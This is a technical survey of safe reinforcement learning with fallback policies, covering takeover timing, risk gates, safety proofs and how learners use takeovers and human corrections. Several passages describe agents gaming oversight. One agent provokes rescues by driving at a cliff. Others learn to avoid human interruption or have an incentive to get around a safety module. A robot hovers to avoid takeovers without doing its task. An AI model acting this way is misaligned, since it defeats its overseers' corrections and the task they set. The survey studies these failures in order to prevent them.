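Even with an accurate detector and a capable safe policy, the system can fail if control switches at the wrong time. The safe policy may take over too late to help, or lose control before the car is out of danger. These timing errors are separate from the detector's false alarms and missed dangers, so better labels will not necessarily remove them.

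### Judging the state or the proposed action

Hilleli and El-Yaniv used a *state gate*, which does not depend on the proposed action, while the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues and the critic in Recovery RL are *action gates*, which do.

Suppose the car is 30 cm from the right-hand verge. A detector estimates the risk of an accident at 5% if the car steers left, 40% if it goes straight on and 90% if it steers right. With a threshold of 30%, an action gate allows the car to steer left and blocks the other two actions. A state gate gives the position a single score and blocks all three actions if that score is too low. The task policy then gets no practice at steering away from the verge. The steering agent also loses reward, because keeping to the lane was not part of the safe policy's objective.

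An action gate is harder to train than a state gate because its detector needs examples of different actions in similar states. A state gate needs only one label per position, which a person can provide by deliberately driving along the verge.

### What a delay costs

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, the steering agent's delay of 70 milliseconds between image and key press meant that the car travelled

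13.9 × 0.07 = 0.97 metres

before a takeover could have any effect. During that time the game kept applying the previous key, which may have been the one steering the car off the road.

The point of no return is the last position from which the safe policy can keep the car on the road. The detector has to fire at least 0.97 metres before this point. If it fires later, the car crashes even though the detector detected the danger and the safe policy chose the right key.

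The margin has to be larger in practice because, with about ten images a second, a danger that arises just after one image may go unnoticed for another tenth of a second. In that time the car can travel up to another 1.4 metres, for a total of about 2.4. If the car is heading at 10 degrees to the road, those 2.4 metres bring it about 40 cm closer to the verge. At 30 degrees, they bring it 1.2 metres closer. A detector that fires at a fixed distance from the verge may therefore fire early enough when the car drifts slowly but too late when it turns sharply.

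### Handing control back

The steering agent used the same threshold in both directions. If the score hovers around that threshold, small errors in the score are enough to make control switch rapidly between the two policies, and the safe policy may never complete a recovery. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which describes a laboratory cart that swings up and balances a pole, warns that rapid switching can wear out motors and make the system unstable. *Eureka* (2026) analyses the same problem in software that switches between two ways of running AI agents, and prevents it by using a separate threshold for each direction, an arrangement known as *hysteresis*.

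Another remedy is a minimum takeover length. The table compares the options on an invented sequence of scores, using the steering agent's scale from −1 (riskiest) to 1 (safest). For simplicity, the scores stay the same whichever policy acts.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One threshold at 0 | task | task | safe | task | safe | task | task | task | task |
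| Take over below 0, return above 0.4 | task | task | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | task | task |
| One threshold at 0, takeover of at least 3 steps | task | task | safe | safe | safe | task | task | task | task |

With one threshold, control switches four times and the safe policy acts on two steps. Using two thresholds reduces the number of switches to two, but the safe policy then acts on five steps. Using the minimum length also reduces it to two, with the safe policy acting on three steps.

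Each remedy can also fail. A minimum length doesn't depend on whether the car has recovered, so control may return at a score of 0.1, where the next small error triggers another takeover. With two thresholds, the task policy may never regain control. If the safe policy stops the car beside the verge at a score of 0.2, the score stays between the thresholds. The laboratory cart had a similar problem. It was supposed to change controllers once the pole reached a certain range of states, but in one run the pole swung for 200 seconds without reaching it.

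*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) points out that even when switches are rare on average, two can come close together, and the state of the system may then grow without limit. Its algorithm therefore also enforces a minimum time between switches. In a system with a fallback, such a rule should apply only to the return of control, since a delay before a takeover could cause an accident. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) allows for emergencies by ending the minimum period early if a safety margin might be breached. *BAT* (2026) trains the switch between two controllers of a humanoid robot and penalises it for changing controllers too often. If one of the controllers were a fallback, that penalty could also discourage necessary takeovers.

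### Whether the safe policy can still succeed

The best moment for a takeover depends on what the safe policy can do. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h towards an obstacle 20 metres ahead. A safe policy that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 13.8 metres to stop, or 14.8 with the delay, so the takeover can wait a little longer. One that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres, so it is already too late. The steering agent's clone could not brake at all. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the particular safe policy can still prevent a collision than to ask how dangerous the state is, because no single measure of danger suits all three policies.

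In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used simulation trials to answer that question for a four-legged robot. Their task policy makes the robot walk at a commanded speed and yield to pushes by an adjustable amount. Their safe policy makes it step in the direction of a strong push to regain balance. They trained both by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, and then built the detector as follows.

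1. They ran the task policy under random commands and pushes, and saved the 150 steps before each fall. At 50 steps a second, the rate on the physical robot, that is three seconds.
2. They trained the safe policy, starting some of its practice episodes from these saved states.
3. They put the simulated robot back into each saved state, ran the safe policy, and labelled the state 1 if the robot recovered and 0 if it fell.
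4. They trained a network to predict the label from the robot's own sensors.

The safe policy takes over when the predicted chance of recovery drops below 0.9. Above that, the task policy can continue because the safe policy could still rescue the robot later. With a threshold of 0.1, the safe policy would take over only once it was likely to fail. In simulation, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.9 increased the share of pushes above 200 newtons that the robot survived, but made little difference for weaker pushes.

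Zhang and colleagues also replaced the network with a simple rule that switched to the safe policy whenever the robot's body tilted faster than 1 radian per second. The robot survived 99.7% of pushes of up to 300 newtons with the network and 99.4% with the rule. For pushes of 300 to 600 newtons, it survived 90.8% with the network and 68.4% with the rule. This is good evidence for the learned switch, but it does not show how much the recovery labels contributed, because the network also had a memory of recent movements, which the rule lacked, and the researchers mention no other settings for the rule. Training the same network to predict falls under the task policy would give a more informative comparison.

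A person pulled a rope to try to make the physical robot fall. The researchers recorded five falls for each of two earlier controllers and none for their own, but they do not report how many pulls their controller withstood. Control returned to the task policy at the same threshold of 0.9, and they do not report how often it switched back and forth between the two policies.

The labels become outdated if the safe policy changes, and collecting them requires a simulator that can restart from any saved state. A physical car cannot be restarted this way, but each takeover tests the safe policy from one state, so a designer could label that state by whether the car recovered. These labels would cover only the states where the detector fired.

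### A risk limit for each action

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the same idea to the proposed action. It defines a *probabilistic safe set*, S(π_safe, a, ε), which contains the states where the agent's probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below ε if it takes action a and then follows the safe policy π_safe. At step t, the task policy may take its proposed action a only if the current state is in S(π_safe, a, ε_t), where ε_t is the risk limit for that step. Otherwise, the safe policy acts.

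In Seaquest, one of the test games, breaking a rule can become unavoidable before the state counts as unsafe. The player controls a submarine and, under one of the tested rules, must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. If the safe policy needs 20 steps to reach the surface, it must take over within 10 steps of the pickup. After that, it can't surface in time, even though no rule has been broken yet.

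Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL's critic causes unnecessary takeovers because it estimates risk under the combined behaviour of both policies. Their own test estimates an action's risk assuming that the safe policy acts from the next step on, so risky actions the task policy might take later do not raise the estimate. As the safe policy improves, the test can allow more of the task policy's actions.

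Control can return to the task policy at any step, because each of that policy's actions has to pass a new test and has its own risk limit. According to the main safety theorem, the probability of a violation over the whole run is at most ε if three conditions hold: the safe policy's own risk from every starting state is below ε, the limits ε_t add up to no more than ε, and the test is always correct. The theorem holds for any task policy. With ε at 0.05 and 100 steps, equal limits would be 0.0005 per step, which the researchers note is usually too cautious.

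The published proof appears to omit one case. Suppose the gate rejects the first proposal, and the safe policy's replacement carries a 4% risk, which the conditions allow. If the task policy then takes actions with a risk of almost 0.05% each on the other 99 steps, which is also allowed, the total risk is about 8.6%. The same reasoning still supports a bound of 2ε, or of ε if the limits also cover the safe policy's initial risk.

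A harder condition to meet is that the test must be correct. If the agent knows the exact probability of every outcome, it can calculate the risk. If it has to estimate the probabilities from experience, the proof requires a number of visits to every pair of state and action that grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² × |S|

where H is the number of steps within which a danger must become apparent, ε′ is a margin of error smaller than ε_t, and |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, H at 10 and ε′ at 0.0004, that comes to more than 60 billion visits per pair, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. The pairs include the dangerous ones, so the agent would have to try those many times before the guarantee applied.

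In practice the method needed far less. In small simulated worlds, it met the intended safety level in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these worlds. Those results are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so they do not measure how safe the agent was at the start. Goodall and Belardinelli used a neural network to predict outcomes in the game Seaquest. The agent earned more reward than the competing methods and had a low rate of violations, but the guarantee would hold only if the network's predictions were accurate enough.

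### One budget for the whole episode

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, limit the total cost of an episode, where cost is a number that measures harm or broken rules. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious safe policy from a simulator or from recorded data. The task policy may act as long as

cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(s, a) < d

where d is the budget and γᵗ discounts future costs. Q_c(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the safe policy.

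Suppose the budget is 5, the agent has already used 2, and γᵗ is 0.5. A familiar action with a predicted future cost of 4 brings the total to 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so the task policy may take it. If another action has the same predicted cost but a less certain outcome, the estimate might include a penalty of 3. The total is then 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5, which exceeds the budget, so the safe policy takes over. SOOPER adds uncertainty to the cost in this way, whereas SEVI has a separate threshold for it.

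The rule as printed would allow control to return at the next step, but the safety proof assumes that the safe policy keeps control for the rest of the episode. The difference matters because the budget limits the average cost across episodes. Suppose the budget is 5 and the safe policy's total cost will be either 0 or 9.8, with equal chances. The average is then 4.9, just within the budget. If control returned to the task policy in the zero-cost episodes, it could incur a cost of almost 5 in each of them, and the average would rise to about 7.4.

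The task policy can cause the same effect before any takeover by taking a risky action. For example, the test permits an action that could lead to either of two states, one from which the safe policy would incur a cost of 0 and one from which it would incur 9.8. If the action leads to the first state, the task policy can use the budget again. The published proof does not appear to rule this out, so the guarantee looks strongest where actions have nearly predictable outcomes. RECREG avoids the problem by setting a separate limit for each permitted action.

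The proof also assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that small changes in state or action have limited effects, and that the true behaviour of the system lies within the model's margin of error. The safe policy must stay within the budget under every initially plausible model of the system, which a policy cloned from a human driver is not guaranteed to do.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the safe policy had trained under slightly different physics. The highest average cost during training stayed within the budget in every task. No other method that met this standard clearly outperformed SOOPER, including SAILR, an earlier method with a backup policy. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in its sensors and motors. Over five runs, it stayed within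 the budget throughout training and ended with roughly twice the safe policy's reward. As in the proof, the budget applied to average cost, so individual episodes could still exceed it.

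## What Q-learning makes of data from takeovers

During a takeover, the replay buffer receives transitions whose actions the task policy did not choose. What the task policy learns from them depends on its learning algorithm and on how the buffer records them.

### Why it does not matter who steered

Q-learning is off-policy, so a transition from a takeover is as valid a sample of Q(s, a) as one from the task policy. Once the car takes action a in state s, the reward and the next state depend on s and a, whichever driver chose a. Q-learning then computes the target using the best next action, regardless of who drives on the next step.

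Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, lacks this property. Its target is

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the car really takes next. Suppose the best action in s′ is worth 10, but the safe policy takes over there and stops the car, which is worth 2. With no immediate reward and γ at 0.9, the Q-learning target is 9 and the Sarsa target is 1.8. The Sarsa agent learns to stay away from places where it tends to lose control, even if the takeovers there are false alarms.

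A valid sample of one action provides little information about another. Q-learning is certain to reach the correct values only if it keeps trying every action in every state, but a safety module prevents some of those trials. The better the module works, the less data the buffer contains on the actions it blocks. Their Q-values therefore remain whatever the network's initial parameters and its experience of other situations produced.

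### Interruptions that do not distort learning

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to keep human interruptions from biasing what an agent learns. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn a bigger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors. This gives the robot a reason to stay inside and sort boxes, although nobody meant to change its task.

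"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. A small example shows how an agent can fail this test. The agent can earn 0.9 on every step by staying where it is, or 1 on every step by moving to a second state. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. Suppose interruptions in the second state force the agent, at least half the time, to take an action that earns nothing. Moving is then worth at most 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task stays where it is. Q-learning still learns a value of 2 for moving, so it moves.

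Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that always obeys an interruption at the edge of a cliff never learns what going forward does, so Orseau and Armstrong have the agent ignore some interruptions at random.

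In one of their schedules, with its constants set to 1, the agent obeys an interruption with probability 1 − 1/√n on its nth visit to a state and explores at random with probability 1/√n. After 10,000 visits, it still ignores one interruption in 100. If there are three actions, it tries any given one on the nth visit with a probability of at least 1/(3n). That adds up to about three trials over 10,000 visits, and the total grows without limit. With a physical car, each of those trials would send it over the cliff. The theorem explains why takeovers need not distort what the car learns about ordinary driving, but it provides no safe way to learn the value of an action that the module always blocks.

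*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the result for Q-learning to any change between the chosen and the executed action. Such an agent has no incentive to disable its safety module or hide from it. It also has no incentive to avoid damaging its own motors, because it values actions as if they always worked as intended.

Langlois and Everitt show that Sarsa, like Q-learning, ignores takeovers if its target uses the next action that the task policy would have picked. The difference between the two algorithms is therefore not due to off-policy versus on-policy learning, as researchers had thought. Methods that evaluate a policy only by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, have an incentive to get around the module. The convergence proofs in both papers cover tables of Q-values, so they don't guarantee the same result for a neural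 network that learns from a buffer of 5,000 frames.

### One takeover at a cliff

A car near a cliff proposes "forward". The safe policy executes "turn" instead, which gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with value 10. The discount factor is 0.9. The car has never gone forward here, so the network's estimate of 12 for "forward" is untested. The designer can record this takeover in several ways.

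| What the buffer stores | Target for "forward" | Target for "turn" |
|---|---|---|
| The executed action | None, so the guess stays at 12 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| The proposed action | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | None |
| The proposed action with a penalty of 5 | −5 + 9 = 4 | None |
| The proposed action with a penalty of 5 and the end of the episode | −5 | None |

If the buffer stores the executed action, the estimate for "turn" moves to its correct value of 9, but the estimate for "forward" is still higher, at 12. The task policy therefore proposes "forward" again on the next visit, and the safe policy has to take over again. The error also spreads backwards. One step before the cliff edge, the target for driving towards it is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Ordinary Q-learning corrects such an overestimate by trying the action and getting a worse result than estimated, but the module prevents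 the action from being tried. Double DQN does not help, because neither copy of the network has trained on "forward". Training on "turn" may shift the estimate for "forward" through shared parameters, but the shift could be in either direction.

Relabelling the transition with the proposed action makes "forward" look harmless. The value of 9 is accurate for a car whose module steps in every time, but disastrously wrong for a car without a module. Relabelling also gives no credit to "turn", the action that saved the car.

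A penalty lowers the value of "forward" to 4. Ending the episode lowers it to −5, because no later reward counts towards it. The episode ends at the takeover only in the learner's record, while the physical car keeps driving.

A designer could also store two transitions, one that gives "turn" its 9 and one that gives "forward" −5. Q-learning can use both, but the "forward" transition would describe something that never happened, so its value would depend on the detector's output.

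### When provoking a takeover pays

In the cliff example, the car could earn the 9 by turning on its own. Suppose instead that the safe policy can do something the task policy cannot, such as brake, and that the task policy's best safe action is worth 6. With relabelling and a penalty p, provoking a takeover is worth 9 − p, which is more than 6 whenever p is below 3. The agent then drives at the cliff in order to be rescued.

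The same thing can happen when the agent merely doesn't know how to rescue itself. Relabelling assigns the 9 to "forward" every time, and the network's estimate for "turn" might stay at 6 even though turning is also worth 9.

A penalty that works in one state may be too small in another. With a penalty of 5, a takeover is worth 4, which is less than a best safe action worth 6 but more than one worth 3. Long takeovers are worth less even without a penalty, because they delay later rewards. If the safe policy needed five steps to reach the state worth 10 and earned nothing on the way, the takeover would be worth 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9, and the agent would do better to take the safe action worth 6.

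Free-riding can cause crashes even while the module stays on, because no detector catches every dangerous action. Suppose it misses one in 100, and the resulting crash counts as −100. Without a penalty for takeovers, driving at the cliff is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 100 ≈ 7.9 on average. This is still more than 6, so the agent keeps doing it and goes over the edge about once per 100 attempts.

Ending the episode at a takeover removes the incentive to trigger one if rewards are never negative, because even a tiny penalty makes a takeover worse than any safe alternative. When rewards are negative, ending the episode can encourage takeovers. For example, an agent that loses 1 on each of the ten steps to its goal expects a discounted total of about −6.5, so it would do better to trigger a takeover that ends the episode with a penalty of 5.

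### How existing methods record takeovers

SEVI stores the executed action, which avoids false records. Shithil and Liu leave the task reward, the value update and the sampling from the buffer unchanged, so the task policy keeps its original objective and learns from data that lean towards safer interactions. But SEVI does not directly correct the value of an overrated action if the safe policy always replaces that action. Its buffer of human demonstrations helps little, since people would seldom demonstrate such an action.

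When the safe policy takes over, Recovery RL stores the transition with the action the task policy proposed instead of the one the safe policy took. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeExplorer* that this treats the safe policy as part of the environment, which is coherent for off-policy Q-learning. The resulting Q-values apply to a robot that will always have the safe policy to fall back on.

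HIRL replaces the reward with a penalty. How large the penalty must be depends on what else the agent can do. The Space Invaders agent could not have received the penalty of 3 that the example calls for, because its rewards were clipped.

### Learners that need their own actions

Many robots learn with PPO, an on-policy method that makes an action more likely if the results were better than expected and less likely if they were worse. This works on average only if the task policy chose the actions. Suppose the task policy chooses "forward" at a cliff, but the safe policy takes over and turns, and the result is better than expected. If the update uses "forward" as the action, it makes "forward" more likely, even though the robot turned. If it uses "turn", it reinforces an action that the task policy might rarely have picked, and how often it does so depends on how often the safe policy turns.

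The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each action by its probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. If the task policy would turn with probability 0.9 and the safe policy with probability 0.001, the transition gets a weight of 900. If the safe policy is deterministic and always outputs the same steering angle, it has no probability density to divide by, so the weight is undefined.

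Daneshmand and colleagues drop the safe policy's actions from the update but keep their consequences. The probability of a whole run is a product of factors for the starting state, the environment's responses, the safe policy's choices and the task policy's choices. Only the last group depends on the task policy's parameters θ. The gradient, which is the direction in which θ should change to increase the average return, is therefore the average of

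(sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps where the task policy acted) × (return of the whole run)

where π is the task policy. A takeover that ends in a fall still lowers the return, and so discourages the actions that led to it. The practical algorithm, SafeExplorer, adds PPO's usual approximations, so its updates are not exactly unbiased.

The proof assumes that the safe policy is fixed and that takeovers depend only on the state. With an action gate, as in HIRL and Recovery RL, the chance of a takeover also depends on the action the task policy proposes, so the formula no longer holds. The formula also maximises the return with the fallback switched on, so it does not by itself discourage free-riding.

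When a takeover of k steps succeeds, SafeExplorer values its start at γᵏ times the value of the state where the task policy regains control, and counts no reward in between. On one of the simulated robots, the average takeover lasted 159 steps, which reduces the later value to about a fifth when γ is 0.99. SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to imitate the safe policy's actions, but only those from successful takeovers.

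### A comparison of the rules in simulation

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane; the four-legged Ant; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. The fallback was a policy they had trained by reinforcement learning to stand upright. It took over when the robot's height and tilt strayed too far from normal, and they relaxed this limit as training went on. For comparison, they added relabelling to PPO, with and without an extra penalty of 1 on every step of a takeover. The table shows the average number of falls over all of training, with ten runs per method.

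| Method | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Final reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a fallback | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Relabelling and penalty | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

On the Ant, relabelling led to more falls than having no fallback. The Ant's fallback was weak, completing only 70% to 91% of its recoveries in a separate test, and the task policy kept getting into states that the fallback could not handle. In other experiments, with a simulated walker, a poor fallback caused about three times as many falls as plain PPO.

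These results are strong evidence against relabelling in an on-policy learner. They do not test Recovery RL itself, because the researchers replaced its learned critic and off-policy training. They also do not show which rule suits Q-learning best. On HalfCheetah, two methods that limit the expected number of falls instead of using a fallback were about as safe as SafeExplorer, with 17 and 9 falls, but earned less reward.

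The unbiased gradient also explains less of SafeExplorer's success than its place in the paper might suggest. Used alone, it gave the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. Imitating successful takeovers added 2,524 to the reward on the Ant, where no variant without this selective imitation reached the researchers' target in more than two of ten runs. A variant that treated the safe policy's transitions as the task policy's own fell 3.4 to 11 times as often as SafeExplorer, but it lacked all three components, so the comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect.

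The fallback also fell while learning to stand. If those falls count towards a single training run, SafeExplorer's advantage over plain PPO shrinks from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on the Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on the Go1. The advantage grows again if several runs share the same fallback.

### Taking the module away

An agent that fell 15 times in training may have learned to stay upright or to rely on the fallback. Daneshmand and colleagues checked which by switching the fallback off after training. On the Ant, SafeExplorer's policy still earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times during the evaluation, while plain PPO earned 299 and fell 939 times. On the Go1 without the fallback, SafeExplorer's policy did better than the others but worse than it had with the fallback. At the end of training on the Go1, the fallback was still in control on about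 5% of steps.

The researchers also prove an upper bound on how much return the task policy can lose when the fallback is removed. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound is informative only if the task policy alone would spend less than 1% of its time outside the safe region, with later steps weighted less.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed their method, SAILR, for removal from the start. Its detector estimates Q̄(s, a), the discounted chance of an accident if the agent takes action a and then follows the safe policy. The safe policy takes over if

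Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, a_safe) > η

where a_safe is the action the safe policy would choose and η is a small threshold. At the cliff, the risks might be 0.9 for "forward" and 0.1 for "turn", so the difference of 0.8 triggers a takeover. In a hopeless skid, where both risks are 0.95, the difference is zero and the task policy keeps control. A gate with a fixed risk limit would hand over there for no benefit.

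SAILR records takeovers as in the last row of the cliff table. It keeps the steps before the takeover, stores the proposed action with a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train on the altered record. The learner never trains on what the safe policy did next, although SAILR can use those data to improve the detector.

The guarantee depends on how well that algorithm solves the altered problem. Call its shortfall from the best possible return ε. Then the learned policy's discounted chance of an accident, without the module, is at most

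Q̄(start) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε

where Q̄(start) is the estimated risk of following the safe policy from the start, and σ allows for risk estimates that are too low. The reasoning behind ε is that every takeover costs at least 1 compared with an allowed action. A policy within ε of the best can therefore trigger takeovers with a discounted probability of at most ε, and removing the module changes nothing in the runs where it would never have stepped in.

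These terms have to be very small for the bound to be useful. Wagener and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ at 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. To keep ε from adding more than 5 percentage points to the risk, the algorithm would have to come within 0.05 of the best return, or one part in 2,000. A threshold η of 0.001 adds another 10 points, and a threshold of 0.01 makes the bound useless.

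The learned policy may also miss out on reward, because the detector rules out some behaviour. Compared with any other policy, including the best one, it loses at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would have triggered a takeover. With P at 1% the first term is 2 points out of 100, and with P at 10% it is 20.

The safe policy only has to be safe from the usual starting states, but the detector must allow at least one action in every state. If it blocks every action in some state, as a state gate does, the agent may still enter that state when the rewards along the way outweigh the penalty, and no finite penalty prevents this in every task. SAILR's rule always allows the safe policy's least risky action, provided the task policy can take it too. If the safe policy relies on a brake or an emergency switch that the task policy lacks, the designer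 has to check separately that a safe alternative exists.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR in two simulations, using PPO to train the policies. In one, a point-shaped robot earned reward for circling fast but had to stay in an area smaller than the circle. In the other, HalfCheetah had to run while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. During training, SAILR had far fewer accidents than three constrained-optimisation methods, and orders of magnitude fewer on HalfCheetah. Most versions of SAILR were safe after the researchers removed the module.

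On HalfCheetah, one version used a simple detector that predicted the height after the next action. It prevented every accident during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without it. The researchers think the detector probably left the agent in states where it blocked every action. Versions that planned several steps ahead had policies that were safe after removal. An accident-free training run is therefore little evidence of how the task policy will behave alone.

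Some modules must be removed after training because they need resources the finished robot will not have, such as a computer for intensive planning. Others can stay, and Daneshmand and colleagues treat their fallback as permanent. A designer considering removal can first leave the module running and count how often it blocks an action proposed by the trained task policy, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong. This shows how often the module still matters without risking an accident, as long as the detector catches the dangerous proposals.

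## Learning values from a person's corrections

In the cliff example, a safety module took over from the robot. When a person takes over instead, the learner can infer that she thought the robot was doing badly, and it sees what she would do in its place. Some methods use only one of these signals, and others use both. Either can mislead the learner, because people often step in late and their corrections can be clumsy.

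### Corrections as extra data

The simplest way to use a correction is to clone it. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) did this as part of the Cycle-of-Learning project. A simulated drone first learned to land from a person's demonstrations. The person then took over whenever it went wrong, and these corrections were added to the training data. For the same amount of human input, the drone landed more reliably than one trained on demonstrations alone. However, as with recovery demonstrations, cloning copies bad corrections as well as good ones.

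HIL-SERL (2024) adds corrections to a replay buffer, and an off-policy algorithm estimates their value from a reward for finishing the task. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how methods of this type sample their data. One buffer holds all the data collected during training, including corrections. A second holds the demonstrations recorded beforehand and another copy of every correction. Each training batch draws equally from both buffers.

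Suppose a person records 2,000 steps of demonstrations and then controls 1,000 of the first 10,000 training steps. If all 12,000 steps were in a single buffer, 25% of the samples would come from the person. With two buffers, half of each batch is entirely human data and the other half is 10% human data, so the total is 55%. The larger share matters because the robot earns a reward only when it succeeds, and most early successes are in the human data.

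HIL-SERL can tolerate a poor correction, since the value of an action depends on what follows it. However, the robot benefits from a good correction only once its value estimates are accurate enough to rank it above other actions, which can take a long time. The method also does not use the person's judgement that the robot was doing badly.

### A takeover as a penalty

RLIF (2023) instead learns from the fact that the person stepped in, without assuming that her correction was good. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a reinforcement-learning method whose only feedback is the intervention signal. The transition just before a takeover gets a negative reward, and ordinary off-policy learning spreads the penalty to earlier steps, much as a safety critic passes risk back from a crash.

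A person can often see that a robot is failing even if she can't do the task well herself, so a policy trained this way can become better than her corrections. But a robot can also avoid takeovers without finishing the task. If it hovers near a cabinet without opening it, it gets the highest possible score, zero, until the person takes over.

Zhang and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated cabinet-opening task. For the first 3,000 steps, the original version did about as well as one that also received rewards for success and penalties for safety violations. The original version's performance then fell rapidly, which they attribute to the lack of guidance towards the goal.

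### A label for each action

HACO (2022) used both kinds of information to train a simulated car without a task reward. It raised the value of the person's action relative to the action she had overruled. Its successor, Proxy Value Propagation or PVP (2023), gave each action a fixed target. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, developed PVP into a method for physical robots called PVP4Real. On every step of a takeover, both versions minimise

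(Q(s, a_h) − B)² + (Q(s, a_n) + B)²

where a_h is the person's action, a_n is the action the task policy proposed, and B is a positive constant, set to 1 in PVP4Real. At the cliff, this pushes the value of "turn" towards 1 and the value of "forward" towards −1.

These labels cover only takeovers. To spread them to other steps, PVP4Real also minimises

(Q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))²

over all the data. This is the Q-learning update with the reward left out. If a person's action is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the action that leads to that state is worth 0.9 and the one before it 0.81. The robot therefore learns to head for situations where it can do what a person did, and nobody has to design a reward.

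As a result, the robot's last action before a takeover can also get a value of 0.9, even if it caused the problem. The best action in the next state is the person's correction, and the update passes part of the correction's value back to the robot's earlier action.

PVP4Real adds a cloning term to PVP's policy training and samples equally from takeovers and the robot's own driving. Peng and colleagues first tested it in a driving simulator, where a trained driving program took the person's place. Over eight runs per method, PVP4Real needed less help than PVP and HACO, and it completed more drives than HACO.

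They then trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. Each training run had 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. For comparison, they also trained the robots to imitate a person's demonstrations of about the same length. The table shows success rates averaged over the situations tested, with 20 trials of each.

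| Task | Clone | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot drives along a corridor with obstacles | 45% | 94% |
| Delivery robot follows a person | 66% | 91% |
| Four-legged robot follows a person | 64% | 100% |

The gap was largest when the four-legged robot was following a person who turned sharply, a behaviour neither robot had trained on. The clone lost the person in all 20 trials, while PVP4Real followed her every time.

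These results are strong for seven minutes of supervision, but they do not show that the values were responsible. PVP4Real trained on situations the robot had got into, whereas the clone trained on a person's own driving, and this difference in data alone had a large effect for the racing kart. A clone trained on the same corrections would have been a better comparison.

PVP4Real also assumes that the person's action is optimal and that the action she overruled was bad. If she takes over needlessly, a good action gets a label of −1. If a detector triggered the takeovers instead, the same would happen after every false alarm.

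### How people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested such assumptions by recording eight people, all experienced in controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated robot arm. Each person supervised three tasks while the arm learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control.

The researchers judged the corrections using value estimates from a reference policy they trained for each task. The robot earned a reward only at the end, so an action's value indicates how many steps remain until success. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.61 means about 50 steps and a value of 0.37 means about 100. An action that leaves 100 steps when the best action leaves 50 gets a score of 2.

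The average score was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. About 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the robot further from success. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

These figures may make the corrections look worse than they were. The reference values come from a neural network, which can be inaccurate for actions unlike those it trained on. Someone who lets go of an object to get a better grip may also seem to be losing progress. Still, corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant, so treating corrections as expert examples would be risky.

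The study also found that people typically stepped in when the robot's recent progress had stalled or reversed, which fits the idea behind UniIntervene's trigger. They didn't seem to be reacting to single bad actions, because by the reference values the robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as at other times.

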